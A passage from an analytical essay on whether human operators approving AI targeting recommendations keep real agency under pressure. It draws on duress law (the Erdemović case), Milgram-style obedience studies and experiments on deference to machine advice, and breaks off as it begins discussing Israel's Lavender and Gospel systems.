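The averages don't show which people the operators spare or how many recommendations each operator handles. If the pressed operator's rare refusals all came when she saw something like Orwell's runner holding up his trousers, they would matter more than the same number of random refusals. An unhurried operator with 20 recommendations spares one person on average and approves 19 attacks. A pressed operator with 1,000 recommendations also spares one on average but approves 999, so the two would look equally merciful if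 an army reported only the number of refusals.

### When pressure removes the option

An operator under pressure can still refuse. Shany and Shereshevsky do not say whether extreme enough pressure could remove that option.

Physical force can plainly take away the operator's ability to refuse. If a sergeant grabs her hand and pushes it onto the "approve" button, she hasn't chosen anything. Locke gives the example of a man whose arm strikes his friend in a convulsion he has no power to stop. Everyone pities such a man, Locke says, because he acts from necessity. A threat, even at gunpoint, still leaves the operator able to refuse, since some people do defy guns. She may have an excellent excuse for giving in, but having an excuse doesn't mean she had no choice.

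Panic is harder to judge. A threat may frighten an operator so badly that she presses "approve" without being able to consider anything else. She has the authority to decline and the decline button works, so by the formal test she has kept her agency. Yet she has no more control over the strike than an operator whose decline button had come loose.

How the operator responds to reasons can distinguish these cases. Suppose the man on the screen were her brother. If she would then decline despite the threat, she is able to refuse and has decided that a stranger's life isn't worth suffering the threatened harm. If she would approve whoever appeared, the threat has removed her ability to refuse as effectively as a cut wire would. Fischer and Ravizza set this part of their standard fairly low. A person has the ability they require if she would act differently for a good enough reason in some circumstances,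 even if she is too weak or frightened to use that ability in most others. The pressured operator has it, because she occasionally declines.

Shany and Shereshevsky could adopt a condition of this kind with little change to their position. It would exclude operators who are incapable of refusing, while still counting nearly everyone who is merely afraid, tired or eager to please. But they would have to give up the claim that authority and a working button are enough, and accept that pressure can affect whether a choice exists as well as how free it is.

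The condition would be difficult for an outside observer to apply. An operator who cannot refuse will approve all 200 recommendations, but the pressured operator who can refuse will also approve all 200 about four times out of five. The observer would have to watch the pressured operator handle about 3,000 recommendations to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing her decline at least one.

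## What does the law on orders and duress show about choice under pressure?

Criminal courts punish soldiers for war crimes committed under heavy pressure from superiors and comrades. Shany and Shereshevsky rely on this to argue that an operator under pressure still has agency. Their inference depends on courts convicting people only for what they could have chosen not to do. Criminal law broadly works that way, but it also excuses some people who could have refused, and in one famous case judges convicted a man after finding that he had no choice.

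### Orders and threats

The law treats an order and a threat differently, even when the same officer issues both. In 1950 the United Nations' International Law Commission set out principles drawn from the Nuremberg trial of Nazi leaders. Under Principle IV, acting on an order does not relieve a person of responsibility, "provided a moral choice was in fact possible to him". This supports Shany and Shereshevsky's position, since it makes responsibility depend on choice. However, a "moral choice" must mean more than the physical ability to refuse. Nearly everyone who receives an order has that ability, so the condition would otherwise exempt hardly anybody.

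Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute of 1998, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, an order excuses a soldier only if he was legally obliged to obey it, he did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful. An article on War on the Rocks, a national security website, discusses the American officer William Calley, who tried to defend himself by citing his orders after the slaughter of civilians at My Lai. Any reasonable person would have known that such an order was illegal.

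Article 31(1)(d) provides a defence of duress for someone who commits a crime because of a threat of imminent death, or of continuing or imminent serious bodily harm, to himself or another person. The accused must act necessarily and reasonably to avoid the threat, and must not intend to cause a greater harm than the one he is trying to avoid. A bad promotion report, a long queue of targets or the laughter of colleagues falls far short of this standard. For the pressures that most operators face, Shany and Shereshevsky are therefore right that the law would usually still hold them responsible.

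A soldier with a gun to his head has the formal ability to refuse an order, but the Rome Statute may excuse him for obeying. *Separate and Dissenting Opinion of Judge Cassese* (1997) explains how orders and threats fit together. A soldier who receives a manifestly unlawful order has a duty to refuse it. If the superior then repeats the order and threatens the soldier's life, the soldier may plead duress, and the order itself no longer matters legally. On this account, the soldier can plead duress only if he first tried to refuse.

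### The farm near Pilica

In July 1995 Dražen Erdemović, a 23-year-old Bosnian Croat serving as a private in the Bosnian Serb army, tried to refuse an order to shoot prisoners. On 16 July his superiors sent him and seven others from his unit to a farm near Pilica, in eastern Bosnia, without telling them why. Buses then brought Muslim men and boys who had surrendered after the fall of Srebrenica, and the soldiers learned they were to shoot them.

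*Prosecutor v. Dražen Erdemović, Judgement* (1997), from the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), summarises Erdemović's account. He at first refused to shoot. The commander at the farm told him that if he didn't want to shoot, he could stand in line with the victims and give the others his rifle. Erdemović said he had seen a superior order someone's death for disobedience, and he had a wife and a baby son. He fired. Between ten in the morning and three in the afternoon the squad killed about 1,200 people, and he thought he had killed about 70 of them himself. At one point he tried to save a man who said he had helped Serbs, but the commander wanted no witnesses.

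The tribunal first sentenced him to ten years. Its judges gave him no credit for the threat, because only his own testimony supported it. On appeal, five judges considered whether duress could be a complete defence, requiring acquittal, for a soldier who kills innocent people. They decided, by three votes to two, that it could only reduce the sentence.

ICTY's *Erdemović Case* (1997), a press summary of the opinions, sets out the reasons of two judges in the majority, McDonald and Vohrah. They found no settled international rule, so they considered what each possible rule would lead to. Civil law countries generally allow duress as a defence to murder, at least in theory, while most common law countries do not. If threats gave soldiers a complete defence, a commander could shield his men from punishment by threatening them. The two judges also thought that trained fighters, whose job carries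 the risk of dying, should resist threats better than civilians. A court could still do justice to the individual by lowering the sentence, in some cases to nothing.

Cassese dissented. He accepted that a soldier can rarely, perhaps never, justify saving his own life by taking someone else's. But the victims at the farm might well have died whatever Erdemović did, and then his refusal would have saved nobody and added his own death. Cassese thought the law should not require martyrdom. He imagined a starved prisoner whose guards will gouge out his eyes unless he kills another prisoner, whom they are about to beat to death anyway. A token sentence would not meet this objection, because any conviction implies that the person should have acted differently. The other dissenter, Judge Stephen, noted that the old English authorities told a man to die rather than kill an innocent person, but had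 not considered victims whom he could not save.

The appeal judges also found that Erdemović had not understood the charges when he pleaded guilty, so he pleaded again before a new panel. This time the prosecution agreed that he had acted under threat of death. In the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Dražen Erdemović, Sentencing Judgement* (1998), the panel found that he had faced a real risk of death and "had no choice in the matter". It sentenced him to five years.

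The same panel listed occasions on which he had taken risks to help people or had refused to kill. After the shootings at the farm, a lieutenant colonel ordered him to join in killing about 500 men held in a public building in Pilica. He refused again, and this time he did not have to take part because three comrades supported him. He had been just as able to say no at the farm, but no one had supported him there. By his account, other soldiers killed the men in Pilica anyway, so although his second refusal greatly changed his own part in the crime, it did not save them.

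### What a conviction proves

Read literally, the 1998 judgement means that a court can convict someone who had no choice, so a conviction does not prove that the defendant had one.

Shany and Shereshevsky could answer that "no choice" is not literally true, since Erdemović could have stood in the line. The joint opinion of McDonald and Vohrah (ICTY, 1997) supports this reading. It quotes the British judge Lord Kilbrandon, who held that a man who gives in to a threat makes "a calculated decision to do what he knows to be wrong". An Italian court likewise found that such a person acts with less freedom but still voluntarily. Ethiopia's penal code of 1957 allowed a complete defence only for absolute physical coercion, while threats merely reduced the penalty. These authorities distinguish force from threats in the same way as the formal view.

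However, if Erdemović kept his agency at the farm, almost everyone keeps it almost all the time, and we learn very little about an operator's decisions from knowing that she has it. McDonald and Vohrah also quote Lord Wilberforce, who compared duress in criminal law with duress in contracts. Someone who signs a contract under threat intends to sign it, but the contract is not legally valid. We could say the same of an operator who approves a strike because her commander has threatened her. She made a decision, but an army that promised human judgement over each strike should not cite that decision as proof that it kept its promise.

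A second difficulty is that the majority's reasons are mostly about deterrence. McDonald and Vohrah accept the prosecution's suggestion that courts might deny the defence and "compensate for the lack of moral choice" at sentencing. They add that the law should serve broader purposes rather than strictly follow logic. A rule adopted on those grounds could be sensible even if soldiers at gunpoint had no real choice. Cassese objected that judges should not choose a rule for its social effects, but the majority did so, whether or not he was right.

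Deterrence presupposes some ability to choose, since punishing people for convulsions would not prevent any. But it requires only that enough people can respond to the prospect of punishment, and punishing one soldier may deter others, including commanders who would like to use threats. A prison sentence may also do little to deter a soldier who expects his own side to shoot him within a minute. The law's willingness to punish soldiers under duress is therefore weak evidence about whether any one of them could have refused.

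Someone who clearly had a choice may have enough agency to be blamed for a crime but less than we want in a person who controls lethal force. Suppose a haulage company threatens to dismiss a lorry driver unless he works 16 hours without a break, and in the last hour he runs a red light and kills a cyclist. A court may well convict him, since he knew he was tired and could have stopped. But the conviction wouldn't show that 16-hour shifts leave drivers in adequate control of their lorries. The court asks whether he deserves punishment, whereas a safety inspector asks whether anyone should drive under those conditions. Shany and Shereshevsky use an answer to the court's question to answer one closer to the inspector's.

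They also apply the legal point to automation bias, where it fits less well. Erdemović knew that his victims were unarmed, but an operator who trusts the software too much may not know that the "ammunition store" is a family's home. The Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge, so an operator who honestly believes a false identification usually commits no crime under it, even if she was careless. The law's treatment of people who knowingly gave in to threats is of little help in understanding someone who never noticed that there was anything to resist.

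### Harm to the person who receives the order

The research on pressure that Shany and Shereshevsky cite further complicates their inference. They cite Talbert and Wolfendale's *War Crimes* (2019) on how military culture and ideology affect soldiers, Bohrer (2012) on how social and cognitive constraints shape moral agency in war, and Minow (2007) on the armed forces' own role in reducing such pressure. If an army can make it easier or harder for its soldiers to refuse, the fact that a soldier was to blame does not show whether the army left him enough room to decide.

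Mohamed (2022) argues in *Abuse by Authority* that an illegal order harms the subordinate who receives it. Courts usually treat the superior as a participant in the subordinate's crime. According to an essay from the American Academy in Berlin, this leaves out the superior's violation of a position of trust and authority. That violation wrongs the subordinate even if the subordinate is guilty. Erdemović's post-traumatic stress was at first so severe that medical experts thought him unfit to stand trial. His suffering doesn't compare with that of the people he killed, but his commanders wronged him as well as them.

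On Mohamed's view, a soldier can therefore be both responsible for a crime and the victim of someone who abused control over him. Shany and Shereshevsky themselves describe Mohamed's article as about abuse that affects a subordinate's agency. Citing it is hard to reconcile with treating the subordinate's responsibility as a sign that his agency is unimpaired.

The argument applies less directly to an operator whose commander bullies her into approving lawful strikes, since he has not ordered a crime. He may still be abusing his authority if the army gave her the decision and he uses his rank to stop her from making it. But commanders are entitled to order lawful attacks, so it would often be unclear whether he had abused his authority.

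### Refusing a lawful strike

The cases on superior orders and duress concern acts that the law forbids, whereas Shany and Shereshevsky want to protect the freedom not to do what the law allows. The law supported Erdemović when he refused to shoot prisoners, but it would not have supported Orwell if he had refused an officer's order to fire at the man holding up his trousers.

American service members must obey lawful orders and disobey manifestly illegal ones (American Constitution Society, 2018). Deccan Herald's *Trump has put the military in an impossible situation* contrasts shooting a prisoner, which is plainly illegal, with bombing a house thought to contain insurgents, which is not. War on the Rocks adds that a soldier cannot refuse an order just because he thinks it tactically unwise. US Army leadership doctrine says that soldiers reject unethical and immoral orders, but Maurer, quoted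 in *Another must read from Dan Maurer* (2024), replies that only illegality gives legal grounds for disobeying. Someone who refuses a lawful but immoral order may show moral courage but has no legal defence.

Soldiers who disobey lawful orders can face severe penalties. Under Article 90 of the American Uniform Code of Military Justice, the maximum punishment for wilfully disobeying a superior commissioned officer's lawful command in time of war is death. In Britain, section 12 of the Armed Forces Act 2006 allows up to ten years' imprisonment for disobeying a lawful command. German law gives more protection to soldiers who refuse on grounds of conscience. In 2005 Germany's Federal Administrative Court cleared a major who had refused to work on military software because he feared that it would support the war in Iraq. The court held that the constitution's protection of conscience extends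 to soldiers, though an officer who refused on a whim could not have relied on it.

Pressing "decline" on the same screen can be lawful or disobedient, depending on what the operator's superiors have told her to do. If the army has authorised her to approve or decline each recommendation, declining is part of her job, although her commander may still reassign her. If her commander has ordered her to approve every target that passes legal review, or has approved the strike himself and told her to carry it out, declining is an offence.

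Shany and Shereshevsky can reply that the operator is able to refuse even then. That reply is consistent, but they then lose the support they hoped to get from criminal law. If the operator gives in to pressure and approves a lawful strike, nobody will prosecute her, so no court will rule on whether she had a choice. A court may, however, punish her for refusing, which is the choice they value.

Some scholars would let officers refuse more orders than the law does. *The Military Officer's Oath to Disobey Lawful but Unethical Orders* argues that an officer should disobey an order that is "illegal or manifestly unethical", report the refusal to superiors at once and accept the risk of punishment. This standard would cover few of the refusals discussed here. For example, shooting a half-dressed enemy messenger is sad, but many decent soldiers would consider it permissible, so an order to do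 it is hardly manifestly unethical.

There are also reasons to limit selective disobedience. War on the Rocks' *Guardians or Guardrails?* warns that civilian control of the armed forces would collapse if the military could disregard presidential orders that it thought unwise or contrary to the country's values. An operator who spares one lorry driver does not threaten civilian control, but a commander who relies on a strike to protect his troops needs to know whether it will happen.

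### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the operator nearest to a failure absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control panel light misled the operators about whether a valve had closed.

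Elish's idea shows how the argument from responsibility to agency could be circular. An army might put a junior operator at the end of a fast targeting process mainly so that somebody will be answerable for each strike. If a strike goes wrong, investigators blame her because she pressed the button. The army then cites her responsibility as evidence that a human was in control, though nobody has checked whether she could have noticed the mistake. Her low rank makes this worse. Cassese cites a Canadian ruling that the lower the rank of someone who obeys an order under duress, the less likely he is to have had any real moral choice.

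DKI APCSS describes the same shift of blame, in which operators who cannot intervene in practice take the blame while senior leaders say they lacked knowledge or control. But it rejects the conclusion that AI leaves nobody responsible, and blames any gap in accountability on institutions that chose badly or were negligent. A US Navy captain is responsible for a collision that happens while she is asleep in her cabin, because she was supposed to build a crew that could sail safely without her. Similarly, a commander who delegates part of an attack to software or subordinates is still responsible for that part.

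This is a good reply to anyone who would excuse everyone because the machine was complicated. If nobody were answerable, armies would have less reason to test their software and staff their headquarters properly. But the sleeping captain poses a problem for Shany and Shereshevsky, because she is responsible for the collision although she had no opportunity to prevent it when it happened. A person can therefore be answerable for an event without being able to stop it. The captain's responsibility rests on earlier decisions about training and watchkeeping. In a targeting headquarters, the comparable decisions include how many recommendations each operator receives and what happens to operators who decline them. If a commander allows 30 seconds per target and an operator misses a family in the building, the commander should answer for setting that limit, and the operator only for what she could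 have seen in that time.

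## How often do people refuse orders or machine advice in experiments?

In psychology experiments, the proportion of people who refuse orders or advice has ranged from none to nine in ten, depending on who gives the order or advice, how sure participants are of their own judgement and what the people around them do. Psychologists can measure this proportion by putting hundreds of people in the same position, whereas courts see only the few soldiers whose cases reach them.

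### Orders from a person

Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, ran the best-known experiments on obedience in the early 1960s. He told volunteers they were helping with a study of memory. An experimenter asked them to give another volunteer an electric shock for each wrong answer and to raise the voltage every time, up to 450 volts. The supposed volunteer was an actor and received no shocks. When a participant hesitated, the experimenter used four set replies, which began with "Please continue" and ended with "You have no other choice, you must go on", but he had no power to punish anyone. In the standard version, 26 of 40 men went to 450 volts, and the other 14 refused at some point.

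Milgram then varied the situation but left the participants' ability to stop unchanged. When the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth of participants continued to 450 volts, the maximum. When participants had to hold the victim's hand down on a metal plate, 30 per cent did. When two actors posing as volunteers refused to go on, only 4 of 40 participants did.

All these people had the same formal ability to refuse. If the groups were comparable, at least 55 per cent of participants would have obeyed in the standard version but refused beside the two rebels. By Fischer and Ravizza's fairly low standard, these people were able to refuse even in the standard version, because a change of company was enough to make them do so. That supports Shany and Shereshevsky's view that people under pressure can still choose. But a commander who wants operators to use their judgement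 would learn more from the difference between refusal rates of 35 and 90 per cent than from the fact that everyone could have stopped.

In a partial replication published in 2009, Jerry Burger ended the session at 150 volts, when the victim first demands to be let out, to protect participants from distress. At that point, 28 of 40 people (70 per cent) were ready to continue, compared with 82.5 per cent in one of Milgram's versions. Another 30 people first watched somebody else refuse, and 63 per cent of them were still ready to continue. One dissenter made much less difference than Milgram's two, but Burger's participants saw the refusal before their own session, while Milgram's dissenters walked out during it.

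Critics doubt that Milgram measured obedience to orders. Some participants suspected that the shocks were fake, and his own records suggest that those who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop. The psychologist Gina Perry listened to the recordings and found that the experimenter often went beyond his four scripted replies, so some participants faced more pressure than others. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that people continued because they believed in the scientific project. In Burger's study, everyone who heard the fourth reply, the only one that sounds like a real command, refused, which fits their view. If they are right, an operator who believes in her unit's mission may approve targets without being ordered to.

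### What orders do to the sense of agency

Emilie Caspar and her colleagues study the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's own actions. They measure it indirectly by having a participant press a key, hear a tone a fraction of a second later and estimate the delay. People tend to perceive the delay as shorter when they act voluntarily, so longer estimates suggest a weaker sense of agency.

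*Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* (Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues, 2025) reports that in studies of civilians, following orders to hurt someone weakened participants' sense of agency and reduced activity in brain networks linked to empathy and guilt when they saw the victim's pain. Two earlier studies found the same sense of agency in military officer cadets as in civilians. None of these studies could compare obedience with refusal, because adult participants almost never refused.

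Tricoche and colleagues wanted to study refusals, but in their pilot studies nobody in the brain scanner disobeyed, because participants thought that disobeying would spoil the research. To encourage refusals, the researchers added a sentence to the instructions: "you are not obliged to follow my instructions". Participants in the pilots could already have pressed the other button, but they seem to have needed to hear that refusing was acceptable.

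In the main experiment, 53 Belgian officer cadets and 56 civilians lay in a scanner and watched live video of another person's hand. In each of two runs, the experimenter told them 80 times to send that person a shock and 40 times not to. They earned five cents for every shock they sent. They had felt the shocks beforehand and believed the victim found them painful, although the researchers had secretly lowered the strength.

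The cadets disobeyed less often than the civilians. Fewer of them fell into the group the researchers call "ultra-prosocial", and none behaved antisocially. The cadets who disobeyed most did so for moral reasons, because of their education, and out of guilt and sadness.

The comparison between cadets and civilians is flawed evidence that military training makes people more obedient, because only the civilians kept their earnings. The cadets could not accept extra pay during working hours and had to give theirs to an association or charity, so a cadet who spared the victim reduced that donation by five cents. Even this small sum may have made obedience easier to justify. The cadets also probably felt less pressure than they would in a real headquarters, since they wore civilian clothes and took orders from a researcher who had no say in their careers.

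Cadets who refused had a weaker sense of agency than civilians who refused. Refusal may feel less like one's own act to people whose profession is built on following orders, which complicates the view that refusal is the clearest expression of agency. But feeling in control is different from being in control, and a cadet who refused still spared someone a shock even if the refusal didn't feel like his own act.

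### When a robot disagrees about the target

Machines can change people's minds without giving orders. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which 135 undergraduates in a laboratory and 423 American adults online played drone operators. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, with a symbol on each marking the people there as enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. Participants answered from memory which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's assessment, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

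The robot told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. It couldn't see the photographs, and it disagreed with participants in half of the rounds, regardless of who was right. When it disagreed, the students reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases and the online participants in 67.3 per cent. The final decision on whether to fire went against the first identification in 61.9 per cent of cases among the students and 66.7 per cent online. The students' first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time, but their accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent in the rounds where the robot disagreed. Online, it fell from 65 to 41.3 per cent.

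The robot's human-like features accounted for hardly any of this deference. Participants gave way in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a version that had a human shape, facial expressions and a stock of polite objections, and in 65.1 per cent with a version that showed its verdicts in a text box. A targeting program that displays text on a screen could therefore be almost as persuasive as a talking humanoid robot.

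Holbrook and colleagues describe the result as overtrust, and trusting this robot was a mistake, but changing their answers could be reasonable given what the participants believed. The online participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Suppose a student knows that she is right 72 per cent of the time and assumes that the robot is right 80 per cent of the time, with each making mistakes independently. When they disagree, the robot will be right about 61 per cent of the time, so she should switch. She would also have had trouble noticing that the robot was unreliable, because nobody told her which answers were correct, and even a robot that good would disagree with her in at least six of 12 rounds about a quarter of the time. The participants' error was mostly in believing that the robot was competent, and an army could correct that belief by telling operators how often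 its software is wrong.

Participants in both groups were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian". Holbrook and colleagues infer that people may be less susceptible to bad advice to do harm than to bad advice to refrain from it. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who relies on an operator to stop a mistaken strike, but most participants who disagreed with the robot still deferred to it.

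### Friend or enemy aircraft

Other research has found much less deference. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. They changed it in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice.

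The gap between that figure and the higher ones for the robot is partly due to how the studies count. Horowitz and Kahn include rounds in which the adviser agreed with the participant, who then almost never had a reason to switch. Their adviser was right or wrong at random, so it would have contradicted people about half of the time. If we count all rounds of the robot experiments too, the students switched in about 30 per cent and the online participants in about 35 per cent. The remaining difference is one of degree.

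Horowitz and Kahn focused mainly on what people knew about AI. With other factors held constant, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched after its advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with somewhat more and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. A short introduction to AI could therefore lead an army's operators to trust it more without making them better at judging when to trust it.

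Less skilled people also switched more often after AI advice. Those who had failed every practice round switched more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect scores. Among the top scorers, describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate from about 16 to 20 per cent. They switched more often, around 24 per cent of the time, when the advice came from an equally well-tested human analyst, and that rate was about the same however well people had done in practice.

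In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the original study who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer for themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials analysed, including those in which the AI was right, and the public did so in 9 per cent. In a statistical model restricted to trials with wrong advice, the rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and about 18 per cent for the public.

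The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it was still in training, but whether it was a person or a machine made little difference to them. Neither distinction had a significant effect on the young civilians. Cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about the benefits of AI but less likely to think it was more accurate than people.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' performance, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The groups also differed in other ways. The civilians came from nine countries and took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. They got 52 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the cadets got 77 per cent. The civilians' score was barely better than guessing between two answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to accept advice. The difference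 between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, so skill alone does not seem to explain it, but military education is only one of the remaining possible explanations.

The study also tested for algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer one's own judgement to a machine's advice even when the machine is more reliable. Both groups apparently showed it often, with cadets rejecting correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. On these figures, rejecting good advice would be a much more common mistake than accepting bad advice.

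The figures for aversion are probably much too high. Kahn and colleagues describe their analysis as covering rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But each participant had five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44 per cent of rounds, so 236 cadets would have produced about 520 rounds with AI advice, and the analysis contains 516. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed, and many of the people counted as rejecting correct advice may simply have kept a correct answer that the AI had confirmed. Kahn and colleagues also caution that people may keep their first answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the AI. The evidence that cadets resist bad advice is therefore stronger than the evidence that they distrust good advice.

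Distrusting a machine's advice can also be deadly, so refusing it is not always a success for human judgement. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew overrode it.

### Moral advice from a machine

The robot and aircraft experiments tested people's judgments about facts, such as whether an aircraft was hostile, but a few studies have tested judgments about values. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American military cadets work for three months on command-and-control exercises with an assistant, which was a robot for 41 of them and a human for the other 21. The cadets then faced a dilemma about a war, with five options. These ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians, with six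 million deaths, to sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers, with four million deaths.

After the cadets made a first choice, the assistant recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Of the cadets with a robot assistant, 48.8 per cent changed their answer, as did 47.6 per cent of those with a human one. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer the first time changed it again.

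The groups were too small for the near-identical percentages to show that robots and people are equally persuasive. The true difference could be about 26 percentage points in either direction. Also, every cadet received advice, so some of those who changed their answers might have done so without it, as people do when asked the same hard question twice.

The cadets' explanations are more informative than the percentages. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Another had moved towards fewer deaths but stopped short of killing only civilians, because that "would make me a monster". A cadet with a human assistant dismissed his advice with "He's an idiot". At most 8 per cent of the explanations at either stage amounted to saying that the cadet was just following the assistant. People who deferred mostly gave the assistant's reasons as their own. This makes their deference hard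 to classify, because adopting an adviser's good argument is part of thinking well, but a person who has been steered may give the same explanation.

After the second piece of advice, every cadet who changed position moved towards protecting civilians. By the end, 19 were more protective than at the start and one was less protective. In a doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff found a similar imbalance. Across nine dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, advice to respect a moral rule reliably changed people's choices, whether it came from an AI or a human, while advice to maximise the number saved had little effect. Together with participants' reluctance to change "civilian" to "enemy", these results suggest that machine advice can more easily dissuade people from killing than persuade them to kill. The effect might be weaker for enemy soldiers, whom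 none of these experiments asked people to spare.

Advice can affect how responsible people feel as well as what they choose. *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prevel and Caspar, 2024) proposed a way to test how autonomous systems influence agency and moral decisions. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. They made these decisions without AI, with an aggressive AI and with a conservative one.

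Both AIs influenced the cadets' decisions in morally difficult situations, and the cadets reported feeling less responsible when working with either. The conservative AI had this effect too, so a wish to share the blame for killing can't fully explain it. Yet an indirect measure of the cadets' sense of agency rose in the morally difficult situations. People may feel closely involved in a hard decision while telling a researcher that it was less their responsibility. Questionnaires could mislead an army about whether its operators feel in charge.

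### Why some people defer and others don't

Uncertainty explains much of the variation. In the robot experiments, participants who held out against the robot began with average confidence of about 66 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for those who gave way. In the aircraft experiments, people who did badly in practice switched more often. The West Point cadets, who resisted wrong advice best, were fairly good at their task and could check it against a printed guide. An operator who has only a grid reference and a confidence score is in a worse position than any of these participants.

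*Demographic influences on trust in artificial intelligence across cognitive domains* reports that people generally trust AI more with computational or low-stakes tasks and are more sceptical of it in areas such as health care and criminal justice. But in the Lieber Institute essay *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), the researcher Anna Greipl argues that people are especially prone to trust technology uncritically in high-pressure situations such as targeting.

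The two claims are compatible if stakes and pressure work in opposite directions. A doctor may check a machine's diagnosis because a patient's life depends on it, but she can't if she has only ten seconds. The robot experiments give some support to this. Holbrook and colleagues showed participants pictures of children and of the devastation after a drone strike, and participants took the task seriously, but most still gave way to the robot. They could take as long as they wanted to answer, but they couldn't look at the evidence again, so caring about the outcome couldn't help them find out who was right.

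Reliable software may make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which Lyell and Coiera found that people made more errors through automation bias when the automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Armies will presumably buy the most accurate software they can get. Their operators may then see hundreds of correct recommendations before the first bad one, whereas participants in these experiments saw ten or twelve rounds with advice that was wrong about half the time. People may therefore refuse more often in the laboratory than in a headquarters with good software, even if they are equally conscientious.

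The order of events supports the same conclusion. In the robot, aircraft and cadet-assistant studies, people gave their own answer before they heard the machine's, whereas the operator of a decision support system usually starts with the recommendation and may never form her own view. Deliberating before receiving any AI advice may reduce overtrust, as Holbrook and colleagues suggest. But their own participants had already chosen an answer and rated their confidence in it, and with poor evidence to go on, they still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed.

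The effect of experience is the least settled. Officer cadets obeyed a human experimenter more than civilians did, but followed wrong advice from an AI less. These findings need not conflict, because a good officer is supposed to carry out legitimate orders and question doubtful information. Doing both is harder when a commander backs a machine's recommendation, because the officer then has a reason to obey it and a reason to check it. Neither experiment tested that situation. Most of the military participants were cadets in their early twenties, who had not yet spent years among comrades and superiors whose opinion mattered to them.

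### Rates of refusal and the value of an unused option

An experiment can show that a change in circumstances makes people refuse more often, but it cannot settle whether those who never refuse have kept their agency, however many people take part. Suppose 100 operators receive the same recommendation, and none declines while the commander is in the room, but 20 decline once he leaves. Shany and Shereshevsky could say that all 100 had agency both times, while Schwarz could say that the commander's presence had deprived at least some of them of it.

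Shany and Shereshevsky also doubt that people defer to machines as much as critics fear. The West Point results give this view some support, at least for people who can check the answer, but the robot experiments are evidence against it when people cannot. Their argument that human control brings restraint can also be tested, because if it is right, people will leave some lawful targets alone.

Hardly any of these studies tested that prediction. Milgram's participants and the Belgian cadets were refusing to hurt someone who had done nothing wrong. Participants in the aircraft studies had to identify aircraft but not fire on them. The cadets who rejected their assistant's first recommendation were mostly protecting civilians, whom international humanitarian law also protects. In all these cases, either refusing was plainly the better choice or the only thing to reject was a factual error,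 whereas Orwell declined to shoot a man he was entitled to kill.

The robot experiments came close to his situation. After the identification, participants could still hold their fire at people they believed to be enemies, and the robot was scripted to ask anyone who did, "you're disengaging when we both agree they are enemies?" But Holbrook and colleagues had told participants that letting enemies go would also lead to civilian deaths. Their measure of decisions to fire compares each final decision with the first identification, so it doesn't distinguish a participant who spared a man she still thought was an enemy from one who had decided he was a civilian.

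The drone task with aggressive and conservative AIs is closer still, because an attack that risks some collateral damage can be lawful. But a cadet who holds fire in that task may be trying to obey the rule on proportionality. To find out how often people spare someone whom the law would let them kill, researchers would have to give operators a target who is clearly lawful to attack, with no civilians nearby and no penalty for letting him go. They could then add a commander who resents refusals, or a long queue, and see how many operators still refuse.

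## What do reports from recent wars show about refusal in practice?

Reports from Gaza and Iran describe many people approving targets but almost nobody declining one. Operators may rarely refuse, or their refusals may go unreported. Neither Israel nor the United States has published how many of its software's recommendations people rejected, so the evidence comes mostly from anonymous officers, leaked findings, and incidents that ended badly or nearly did.

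### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Reports on the war in Gaza focus on two Israeli programs. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender reportedly marks individuals as suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad.

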